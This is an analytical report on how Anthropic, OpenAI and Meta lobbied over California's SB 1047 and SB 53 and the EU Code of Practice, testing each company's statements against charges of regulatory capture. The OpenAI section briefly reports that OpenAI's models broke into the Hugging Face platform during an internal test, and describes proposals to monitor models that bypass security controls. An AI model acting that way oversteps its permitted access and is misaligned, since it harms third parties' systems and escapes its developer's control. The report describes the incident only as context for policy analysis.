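The committee amended the bill in mid-August, and on 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this". The letter was well short of an endorsement, since Amodei listed advantages and disadvantages to inform Newsom's decision but did not ask him to sign the bill.

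The advantages mostly concerned other companies' behaviour. Some developers still had no safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented any of them from misleading the public about their tests. Anthropic said it invested heavily in safety and wanted the law to encourage the same attitude across the industry. This is consistent with wanting to bind less careful competitors, but a company hoping to raise its rivals' costs could have written the same thing.

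Anthropic's remaining concerns were about the state's powers. The amendments had abolished the Frontier Model Division, but the California Legislature created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency and gave the agency some of the Division's work. The agency could set binding requirements for auditors, who would check compliance with every duty in the bill, including the loosely worded duty of reasonable care. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm. Anthropic thought these burdens would probably be manageable if officials used their powers carefully.

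Amodei's letter also listed three elements that Anthropic considered essential in any law on frontier AI: transparency about safety practices, incentives to make those practices effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. Without the incentives, Amodei warned, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He suggested creating these incentives through liability, private regulators or insurance rules, and thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

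### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature's deadline. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED (2025). This time it openly encouraged California to pass the bill. Anthropic still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but it expected AI to advance before Congress acted.

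Anthropic said it backed the bill mainly because, without a legal duty to disclose, companies building more powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. It said SB 53 would create a "level playing field" by making disclosure compulsory for all of them. Anthropic added that it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did much of what the bill required. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little, but it would also be a poor way to raise costs for its best-known rivals.

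Anthropic wanted the law to go further. It worried that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. It did not ask for liability, independent audits or larger penalties.

That omission is hard to reconcile with the August 2024 letter. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework, which is close to the outcome Anthropic had warned about when it called stronger incentives essential. Anthropic may have concluded from Newsom's veto that California would not pass anything stricter, or it may have become more comfortable with a lighter law, but its public statements don't show which.

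Anthropic also described SB 1047 more harshly in 2025 than it had in August 2024. In endorsing SB 53, it criticised the vetoed bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", whereas in its August letter it had called the required protocols "flexible policies". Amodei told KQED that SB 1047 had given him "mixed feelings" because it would have required developers to comply with precise tests that might soon be out of date. His criticism fits the July 2024 version of the bill better than the one that reached Newsom.

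### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The table compares Anthropic's main requests of July 2024 with the final text of SB 1047 and with SB 53.

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished the Division, but created a Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
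| Company-written protocols | Let each company decide the content and publish a redacted copy | Company wrote and published the protocol, which had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care | Company writes and publishes the framework, which must address ten topics |
| Enforcement before harm | Only for a missing or unimplemented protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions without that condition | Penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework |
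| Liability after a catastrophe | Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Included | No such provision |
| Incident reports | 15 days instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Contractors and whistleblowing | Protect only direct employees, and only for reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protected contractors' and subcontractors' workers too, and reports of unreasonable risk | Protects employees who work on safety risks; covers serious dangers as well as breaches |
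| Cloud customers | Drop the duty to identify large buyers of computing power | Kept the duty | No such duty |
| Definition of catastrophe | Exclude US military and intelligence operations; drop the catch-all for other grave harms | No military exclusion; kept the catch-all | Excludes lawful federal activity; no catch-all |
| Test records | Expect less precision and reproducibility | Required enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Requires summaries of risk assessments and their results |

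In most of these rows, SB 53 is closer than SB 1047 to what Anthropic wanted. The exception is liability, which was central to Anthropic's proposal. The legislature included it in SB 1047 but left it out of SB 53. SB 53 is also stricter than the July 2024 letter in places. According to *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, and the developer bears the burden of proof once they make an initial showing.

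The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic wrote any of SB 53. A California Senate floor analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credit the Joint California Policy Working Group. Companies' existing frameworks were another obvious model.

Other companies probably shaped the text too. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, three days before Anthropic endorsed it, and KQED's account of the changes cited a Politico report of apparent input from OpenAI and others. The 15-day deadline is specific enough that the drafters may have taken it from Anthropic's letter, but another company could have asked for the same deadline.

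Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the Working Group, will join the company as its first chief global affairs officer. Because the appointment came after the law passed, it is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the group's report. Critics who suspect capture could still reasonably ask when he and the company first discussed the job.

### The charge that Anthropic weakened SB 1047

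When the July 2024 letter became public, its central proposal alarmed some people on AI safety forums. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of deciding in advance what precautions they should take. People who fear a disaster with mass casualties would much rather prevent it than punish a company afterwards.

The letter largely supports the critics' account of what Anthropic asked for. Nearly every request removed a duty, narrowed one or took a power away from the state. The main additions were the liability clause and the publication of protocols, which companies would have filed with the Frontier Model Division under the July bill. Anthropic complained that staff needed time to respond to an incident. Tripling or quadrupling the 72-hour deadline would have addressed that, but Anthropic asked for five times as long.

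It is less clear whether Anthropic caused the changes. It told Newsom that the legislature had adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others, but the bill faced broad opposition and other groups were also asking for changes. Newsom vetoed even the softened version, so he seems unlikely to have signed the original. Anthropic's requests probably did weaken the bill, but California might not have gotten a stricter law without them.

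A company that cared only about its own convenience had little reason to propose sharing liability for other people's misuse of its models. But liability for a rare event costs a company almost nothing in an ordinary year, while audits and state supervision cost money every year. Anthropic's offer is therefore some evidence against weakening capture, but not strong evidence. Its argument that regulators might choose the wrong precautions was also a serious one in 2024, when the oldest company framework was less than a year old.

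### The EU Code and the first compliance framework

In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice. It wrote that the Code promoted transparency, safety and accountability, and that the safety frameworks the Code required built on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It also praised flexible rules, because it had revised its policy several times as it learned from using it. Its statement does not mention copyright, although the Code has a chapter on it. On 1 August the news service MLex listed Anthropic among the signatories in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

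Anthropic's signature on the EU Code is weaker evidence of its motives than either California letter. The AI Act's duties applied whether or not a company signed, so a company that already had a safety framework had little to lose by signing, whatever it thought about regulation.

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such a plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sets out tiers for judging how dangerous a model's capabilities are and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

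Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the law. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its compliance framework, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder for the state to enforce, although the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies. Anthropic argued in the same announcement that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments, but among Anthropic's own commitments, this is fully true only of those in its compliance framework.

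It also called for a federal transparency law with lightweight requirements that would apply only to the largest developers, and so leave startups alone.

### The charge of capture through fear

At a conference in Berkeley, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, gave the speech that provoked Sacks. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that the creatures are real when the light goes on. Clark said he was "deeply afraid" because AI systems were becoming more capable and starting to help build their successors, and their developers did not fully understand them.

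Sacks responded on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

One passage in the speech gives Sacks some support. Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and he wanted a transparency system in place before a crisis came. But the policies he asked for were modest. He urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor harm to users' mental health and publish information about misaligned systems. He did not propose a licence or any other barrier to new companies.

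Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing", The Decoder reported. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some.

A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive published a longer reply that did not name Sacks, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its duty to publish safety protocols. He wrote that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups and "in fact proposed an early version of it". He added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

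The argument about customers answers only part of the charge, because startups that build products on Claude bring Anthropic revenue but those that train their own frontier models compete with it. The exemption is better evidence, because it protects competitors as well as customers. Neither 2024 letter contains a revenue threshold, so the claim that Anthropic proposed an early version rests on Amodei's word. The letters do show that the company wanted to exempt smaller developers more than a year before Sacks accused it of targeting them.

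Anthropic may also have supported the exemption partly to protect its reputation. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," Amodei told KQED when the company endorsed SB 53. The exemption therefore reveals less about his private motives, but a rule that exempts startups still doesn't keep them out of the market.

Sacks also overstates Anthropic's responsibility for regulation in California. Wiener wrote both bills, outside groups backed SB 53, and Anthropic refused to support the strictest version of SB 1047. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably helped the bill in its final week, but it was far from the main cause of state regulation.

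The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". If Baker's account is accurate, it would bear on intent, but he heard it second-hand. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks repeated the capture charge and warned that a federal regulator would leave models waiting for approval.

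Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The 2024 letters support his claim about smaller companies but fit poorly with his claim about slowing frontier companies, since most of the July requests would have reduced the duties of frontier developers, including Anthropic. The letters also fit poorly with Sacks's account, because a company seeking strict rules that only it could meet would not have asked for so many deletions.

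In July 2026 Amodei went beyond transparency and called for mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities, Quartz (2026) reported. Compulsory testing could burden a rival that releases open-weight models, so Sacks's charge has more force against this proposal than against SB 53. But Anthropic had already suggested in its August 2024 letter that prescriptive rules might become appropriate within two or three years, so it is hard to dismiss that reasoning as an excuse invented later. Anthropic had also grown much larger since the letter, though, and protective capture would predict the same change.

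## OpenAI: opposition to SB 1047 and the request for harmonized rules

OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, the same day Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom to express Anthropic's cautious approval of the bill. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter and Congress to pass mandatory rules. OpenAI wanted a single national standard throughout, but its position changed on what that standard should require and what states should do in the meantime.

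### The letter against SB 1047

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the company's position in a letter to Scott Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). He supported the bill's focus on safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

Kwon's main reason was national security. He argued that federal bodies such as the Department of Commerce and the National Security Council knew more than state agencies about threats such as chemical and biological weapons, and that if states competed with them for the few available specialists, both would have less expertise. He also thought federal authorities should decide how to balance open and closed models, because the choice affects export controls and investment rules.

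Kwon's other arguments were economic. He wrote that federal policy would encourage innovation better than a "patchwork of state laws", and compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which are regulated mainly by the federal government. He warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. He left states a role in matters such as biased hiring, deepfakes and the construction of data centers.

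Most of Kwon's arguments are about who should regulate. The national security and patchwork arguments would apply equally to a state bill half as strict as SB 1047. The warnings about innovation and talent depend on the bill's content, but Kwon didn't connect them to any particular duty, so his letter doesn't show whether OpenAI objected to the audits, the liability, the shutdown requirement or the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic, by contrast, listed the changes it wanted in its July 2024 letter.

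Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is essentially right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board only to argue that the federal government should handle such work. Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", but Kwon's letter contains no such concession.

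Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the problem, but he doubted that it would. He said that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have had no protection for their data.

The federal measures in Kwon's letter support Wiener's doubts. Kwon cited voluntary commitments, a presidential executive order and three bills that OpenAI supported. He wrote that one bill would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would train workers. None of the bills, as he described them, would have required developers to write a safety protocol or made them liable for a catastrophe.

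Two former OpenAI employees answered the letter two days later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely and honestly. They were not neutral, but their best arguments don't depend on their view of the company. They pointed out that Congress could still override SB 1047 with a law of its own, so the bill would not have prevented a federal standard. This weakens the patchwork argument but doesn't refute it, because other states might have passed different laws while Congress delayed.

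They also noted that leaving California would not have exempted a company from the bill, which applied to anyone doing business in the state. They wrote that OpenAI had raised the same fear about the EU's AI Act and that the exodus never happened.

Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at the AI summit in Seoul. If so, OpenAI probably objected more to enforcement than to the precautions. But this argument understates how much the bill would have changed, because voluntary commitments carry no fines, damages or court orders.

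### Signing the EU Code

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that it was the second leading AI company to do so, after France's Mistral. In its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the current version. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the board and the Commission later confirmed that the Code was adequate.

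OpenAI said the Code reinforced what the company already did. It had published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023 and updated it in April 2025, and it already released system cards with its major models, so the safety chapter would have added relatively little work.

Most of the announcement was about business in Europe. OpenAI complained that regulation had too often received the most attention there and said it would use the Code as a "springboard" for a campaign to build AI infrastructure. It had also asked to join groups bidding to build large EU-backed computing centers, so it stood to benefit commercially from goodwill in Brussels. The company wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European startups.

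OpenAI's signature on the EU Code, like Anthropic's, is weak evidence that the company welcomed regulation, but it fits OpenAI's stated preference for one set of rules across a large market.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. This was OpenAI's own account, not a finding of compliance by the AI Office.

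### The request for deemed compliance

A month after announcing that it would sign the Code, OpenAI tried to get California to count its signature toward compliance with state law. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), never named the bill but was clearly aimed at it.

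Lehane began by asking California to avoid duplicating or contradicting the safety rules of "similar democratic regimes". He then cited OpenAI's intention to sign the Code and its agreement to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models for capabilities that matter to national security. He said OpenAI had announced its plan to sign the Code the previous week, but the announcement was a month old.

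His main request, based on these, was that California "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they either signed a parallel framework such as the Code or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear, and to avoid a liability regime that would push startups out of California. He warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act. In a post presenting the letter, OpenAI (2025) said the act had made it much harder to build housing in the state.

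He also wrote that national frameworks could support tests that a state could not run, because the tests needed sensitive information and national security expertise. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to follow inconsistent ones. He closed by saying OpenAI would consider being the first to sign a "California Approach" that reinforced the federal and European standards.

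Deemed compliance usually requires a company to meet the other standard, but Lehane's version required only that it sign up to it. As he worded it, a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would still have counted as compliant in California. His letter was not draft legislation, and lawmakers could have added conditions. The table takes the request literally and applies it to SB 53 as the legislature passed it.

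| SB 53 duty on large developers | Effect for a company that signed the Code | Effect for a company with only a CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Framework goes to the EU's AI Office; no guarantee that the public sees it | No duty to write or publish one |
| Follow that framework | European Commission can act; California cannot | No regulator can penalise a breach |
| Publish risk summaries with each new model | Report goes to the AI Office | CAISI sees its own test results, which may stay secret |
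| Send California summaries of risks from internal use | No summaries to California | No summaries to California |
| Report critical safety incidents to California | Serious incidents go to the AI Office instead | Only whatever the agreement requires |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | California's new ban does not apply | California's new ban does not apply |
| Protect whistleblowers who work on safety risks | Unclear whether the request covered this; older state whistleblower law still applies | Same as for a signatory of the Code |
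| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No California penalty; EU fines possible from August 2026 | No penalty from either |

A company that signed the Code would still have had binding duties under the AI Act, with much larger maximum fines than California's. But the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so it might not have covered a model sold only in the United States. SB 53 also took effect seven months before the Commission's enforcement powers, and during that time a signatory could have broken its own safety framework without risking a penalty from California or the EU.

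The CAISI route would have removed much more. An agreement to let a federal agency test models may produce useful information about dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't make the company publish a framework or follow it.

nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique on Substack, distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and reduces duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Substitution lets compliance with one framework cancel another. The critique puts Lehane's request in the second category and objects that the Code is voluntary and weaker than SB 53 on public disclosure. It adds that CAISI concentrates on national security, and that its agreements tend to be voluntary arrangements for particular tests.

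The criticism is persuasive about CAISI but overstated about the Code, because the duties behind the Code are mandatory. The criticism is right that the public would have lost information in either case.

OpenAI's concern about duplication was reasonable in general. It said about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year, some of which could become inconsistent rules. If ten states each required a differently organised safety framework, a company would spend time rewriting its documents without making anyone safer.

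SB 53 created little duplication, however. A company could use a system card as its transparency report and reuse much of a framework written for the EU. The argument about capacity was weaker still, since companies had to publish their own assessments and California did not have to test models. The state could have avoided most of the duplicate work by accepting the same documents as the EU while keeping its power to penalise false or broken promises.

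The request for a CAISI exemption therefore points towards weakening capture, because a company that only wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork would not have needed to replace nearly all of SB 53 with a testing agreement. The letter is poor evidence of protective capture, because Lehane wanted small developers exempt and large rivals could have used the same two routes as OpenAI.

### What SB 53 allows instead

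The California Legislature gave federal standards a much smaller role in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal text must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

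A developer that wants to use a designated standard must declare this to the Office. The state then deems the developer compliant with the incident-reporting section as long as it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates SB 53, and a large developer can still face a California penalty. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

The provision is quite different from what Lehane had asked for. Signing the EU Code does not count toward compliance with SB 53, and an agreement between OpenAI and CAISI would not qualify because it is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Even under a designated federal standard, developers would still have to publish and follow a safety framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) called the provision a "safe harbor", which is reasonable for incident reports but could suggest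 that it covers the whole law.

Other parts of SB 53 also take account of federal rules. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a testing agreement were such a contract and barred OpenAI from publishing certain results, OpenAI could withhold them but would still have to follow the rest of SB 53. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers. Its recommendations must align with federal definitions where these suit the law's purposes.

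After Lehane's letter, the Assembly raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and dropped the future audit requirement. The higher threshold helped smaller companies, as Lehane had asked, though other groups may have wanted it too. Dropping the audit requirement benefited OpenAI directly.

When Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025), with the caveat "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The remark overstates the scope of the federal provision and is better read as a hope about what California would do once federal rules existed.

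News reports differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Politico reported at the time that OpenAI had not publicly opposed it (cited in Becker's Hospital Review, *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*). Lima-Strong wrote that OpenAI had not openly championed it either (2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). But Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the company had lobbied against the law (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

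OpenAI did not publicly call for SB 53's defeat, but it asked for an exemption from most of what the bill would have required of it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that Lehane's letter never mentioned SB 53 and concludes that OpenAI's later support was a change of emphasis, which is too generous to OpenAI.

### Stricter state law and mandatory national rules

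By the summer of 2026, OpenAI openly supported SB 53. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) proposed "reverse federalism", in which states would pass similar laws until they had created a national standard in practice, which Congress could then adopt. He wanted the laws to all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He welcomed the moves California, New York and Illinois had made towards this model.

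OpenAI's post accepting compulsory audits appeared on 15 July, six days before the company disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Accepting audits was a change from 2025, when OpenAI had wanted California to accept a testing agreement instead of state duties.

Lehane still wanted to limit what states did. He warned against "mission creep" and argued that federal experts, who have access to classified systems, should handle national security risks and highly technical reviews. Kwon had made much the same argument in 2024. Lehane also wanted CAISI to help prevent harm, so OpenAI was now asking for a stronger federal tester as well as asking states to leave the subject alone.

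Gizmodo, citing Politico, described reverse federalism more critically, as a lobbying effort to make the patchwork of state laws as favorable as possible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives some support to this reading. Its comparison of frontier AI rules found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. OpenAI could therefore support a common standard that required little of it.

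On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team went further and proposed amending SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that the Hugging Face break-in had fallen outside the law's disclosure rules. Those rules cover a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls, as quoted in Willing's (2026) *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*.

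SB 53 largely lets developers choose their own precautions, whereas OpenAI's amendment would have required a particular safeguard. It was also narrow, targeting almost exactly the kind of incident OpenAI had just had.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duty could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a rival that had not would have had to spend more to comply. Kimura also accepted that such protections might be necessary.

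His objection is stronger for large rivals than for startups, because smaller developers would have been exempt if California had applied the duty only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI would also have had to use computing power on monitoring each time it trained a model. The proposal fits protective capture better than anything in OpenAI's earlier letters, but a company that had learned from a serious failure or wanted to repair its reputation might also have made it.

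The timing of OpenAI's request makes it weaker evidence. California's legislative session was in its final days, and The Next Web reported that Politico considered it unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, found the company's claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

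OpenAI took its case to Congress less than three weeks later. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. In August he had suggested early 2027, but he now wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, which was expected in December according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

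He also wanted the law to make developers monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates human intent or established limits. If a model breached another organisation's security during development and accessed, altered or destroyed protected material, its developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but was still working out which ones the law should cover.

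The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The article lists mandatory alignment checks before deployment among OpenAI's legal demands, although Lehane described these checks as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model. It also omits his request to confine the rules to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exclude startups. He opposed using the law to restrict open-weight models in general and said the rules should not entrench established companies.

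These proposals reverse important parts of OpenAI's earlier position. In 2024 Kwon wanted states to leave frontier safety to the federal government and relied heavily on voluntary federal measures. In 2026 Lehane wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress passed binding rules, and he backed four more California bills. He said OpenAI was supporting some of them for the first time because of the recent jump in capabilities.

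OpenAI has continued to ask for one standard since the change. Lehane still preferred that federal experts carry out technical assessments, and he wanted states to adopt similar rules that Congress could later turn into national law. He added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", which leaves more room for stricter rules than his 2025 letter did.

He did not specify whether states could go further than the national standard once it existed. His phrase "until Congress acts" suggests that the states' role might then shrink. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also personally funding a political group that campaigned against state AI rules. If OpenAI backs a federal law at least as strict as the state laws it replaces, avoiding duplication would be a good explanation for its position. If OpenAI backs a weaker law that overrides them, it would be asking Congress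 for much the same relief it sought from California in 2025.

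## Meta: refusal to sign the EU Code

Meta opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" on the day Newsom signed it, and refused to sign any chapter of the EU Code. In California it argued that strict rules would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, such as its own Llama series. Meta might have refused to sign the Code for the same reason, but it didn't mention open weights in its statement on the Code.

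### The statement of July 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* also quotes his warning that the Code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and "stunt" European companies that wanted to build on it.

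Kaplan didn't name any measure that went too far or explain what was uncertain. To support the warning about European companies, he cited a letter from 44 large businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and SAP (TipRanks, *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*). Those businesses wanted the Commission to "Stop the Clock" by delaying the AI Act's rules. Meta's refusal to sign the Code could not delay them, because the Act's duties for new models began two weeks later either way.

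The Commission had already clarified that signatories could leave out individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out. Meta could therefore have signed the transparency chapter alone, or rejected only the copyright chapter. Its refusal of all three chapters suggests that it objected to more than one subject, or that it did not want to support the EU's approach politically.

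In 2024 Meta had also declined to join the AI Pact, which asked companies to adopt the Act's main duties voluntarily before the deadline. About 100 companies joined, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the AI Act

The European Commission addressed this question in its Q&A on the Code. The law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, quotes the official position that the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". A comparison of a few measures with the Act shows that both this claim and Kaplan's "far beyond" are overstatements.

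Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rights reservations, the notices in which copyright owners forbid text and data mining. Measure 1.3 of the Code requires signatories' web crawlers to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated programs may not fetch. This is a practical way to do what the Act already requires.

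Measure 1.2 is a little further from the Act's wording. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* says that signatories' crawlers may not bypass technical protections and must avoid websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The Act doesn't mention such websites. But EU law allows text and data mining only of works the miner can lawfully access, so a copyright policy that ignored piracy sites would be hard to defend.

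Kaplan's complaint is stronger against Measure 1.4, which requires technical safeguards to stop a model from reproducing training content in ways that infringe copyright. Article 53 does not mention a model's outputs, and the measure's stated purpose is to reduce infringement by downstream systems, which other companies may have built. The drafters had already softened this part. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, noted that the final Code dropped a measure against "memorisation" inside the model itself.

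In the safety chapter, Measure 3.5 on monitoring a model after release has a clear basis in the Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's use. Under Commitment 8, a company agrees to divide responsibility for risk into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people in those roles enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Article 55 doesn't mention any of these steps, although a company with nobody in charge of risk would struggle to comply with the article.

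Commitment 8 also gives some support to the complaint about legal uncertainty. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed the commitment's legal meaning. It focused on the four roles because they most needed clarification.

But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty. Meta still has to work out which alternative measures the AI Office will accept as adequate, and it has much less text to guide it than a signatory trying to work out what "risk ownership" means. If Meta mainly wanted legal certainty, signing would probably have served it better.

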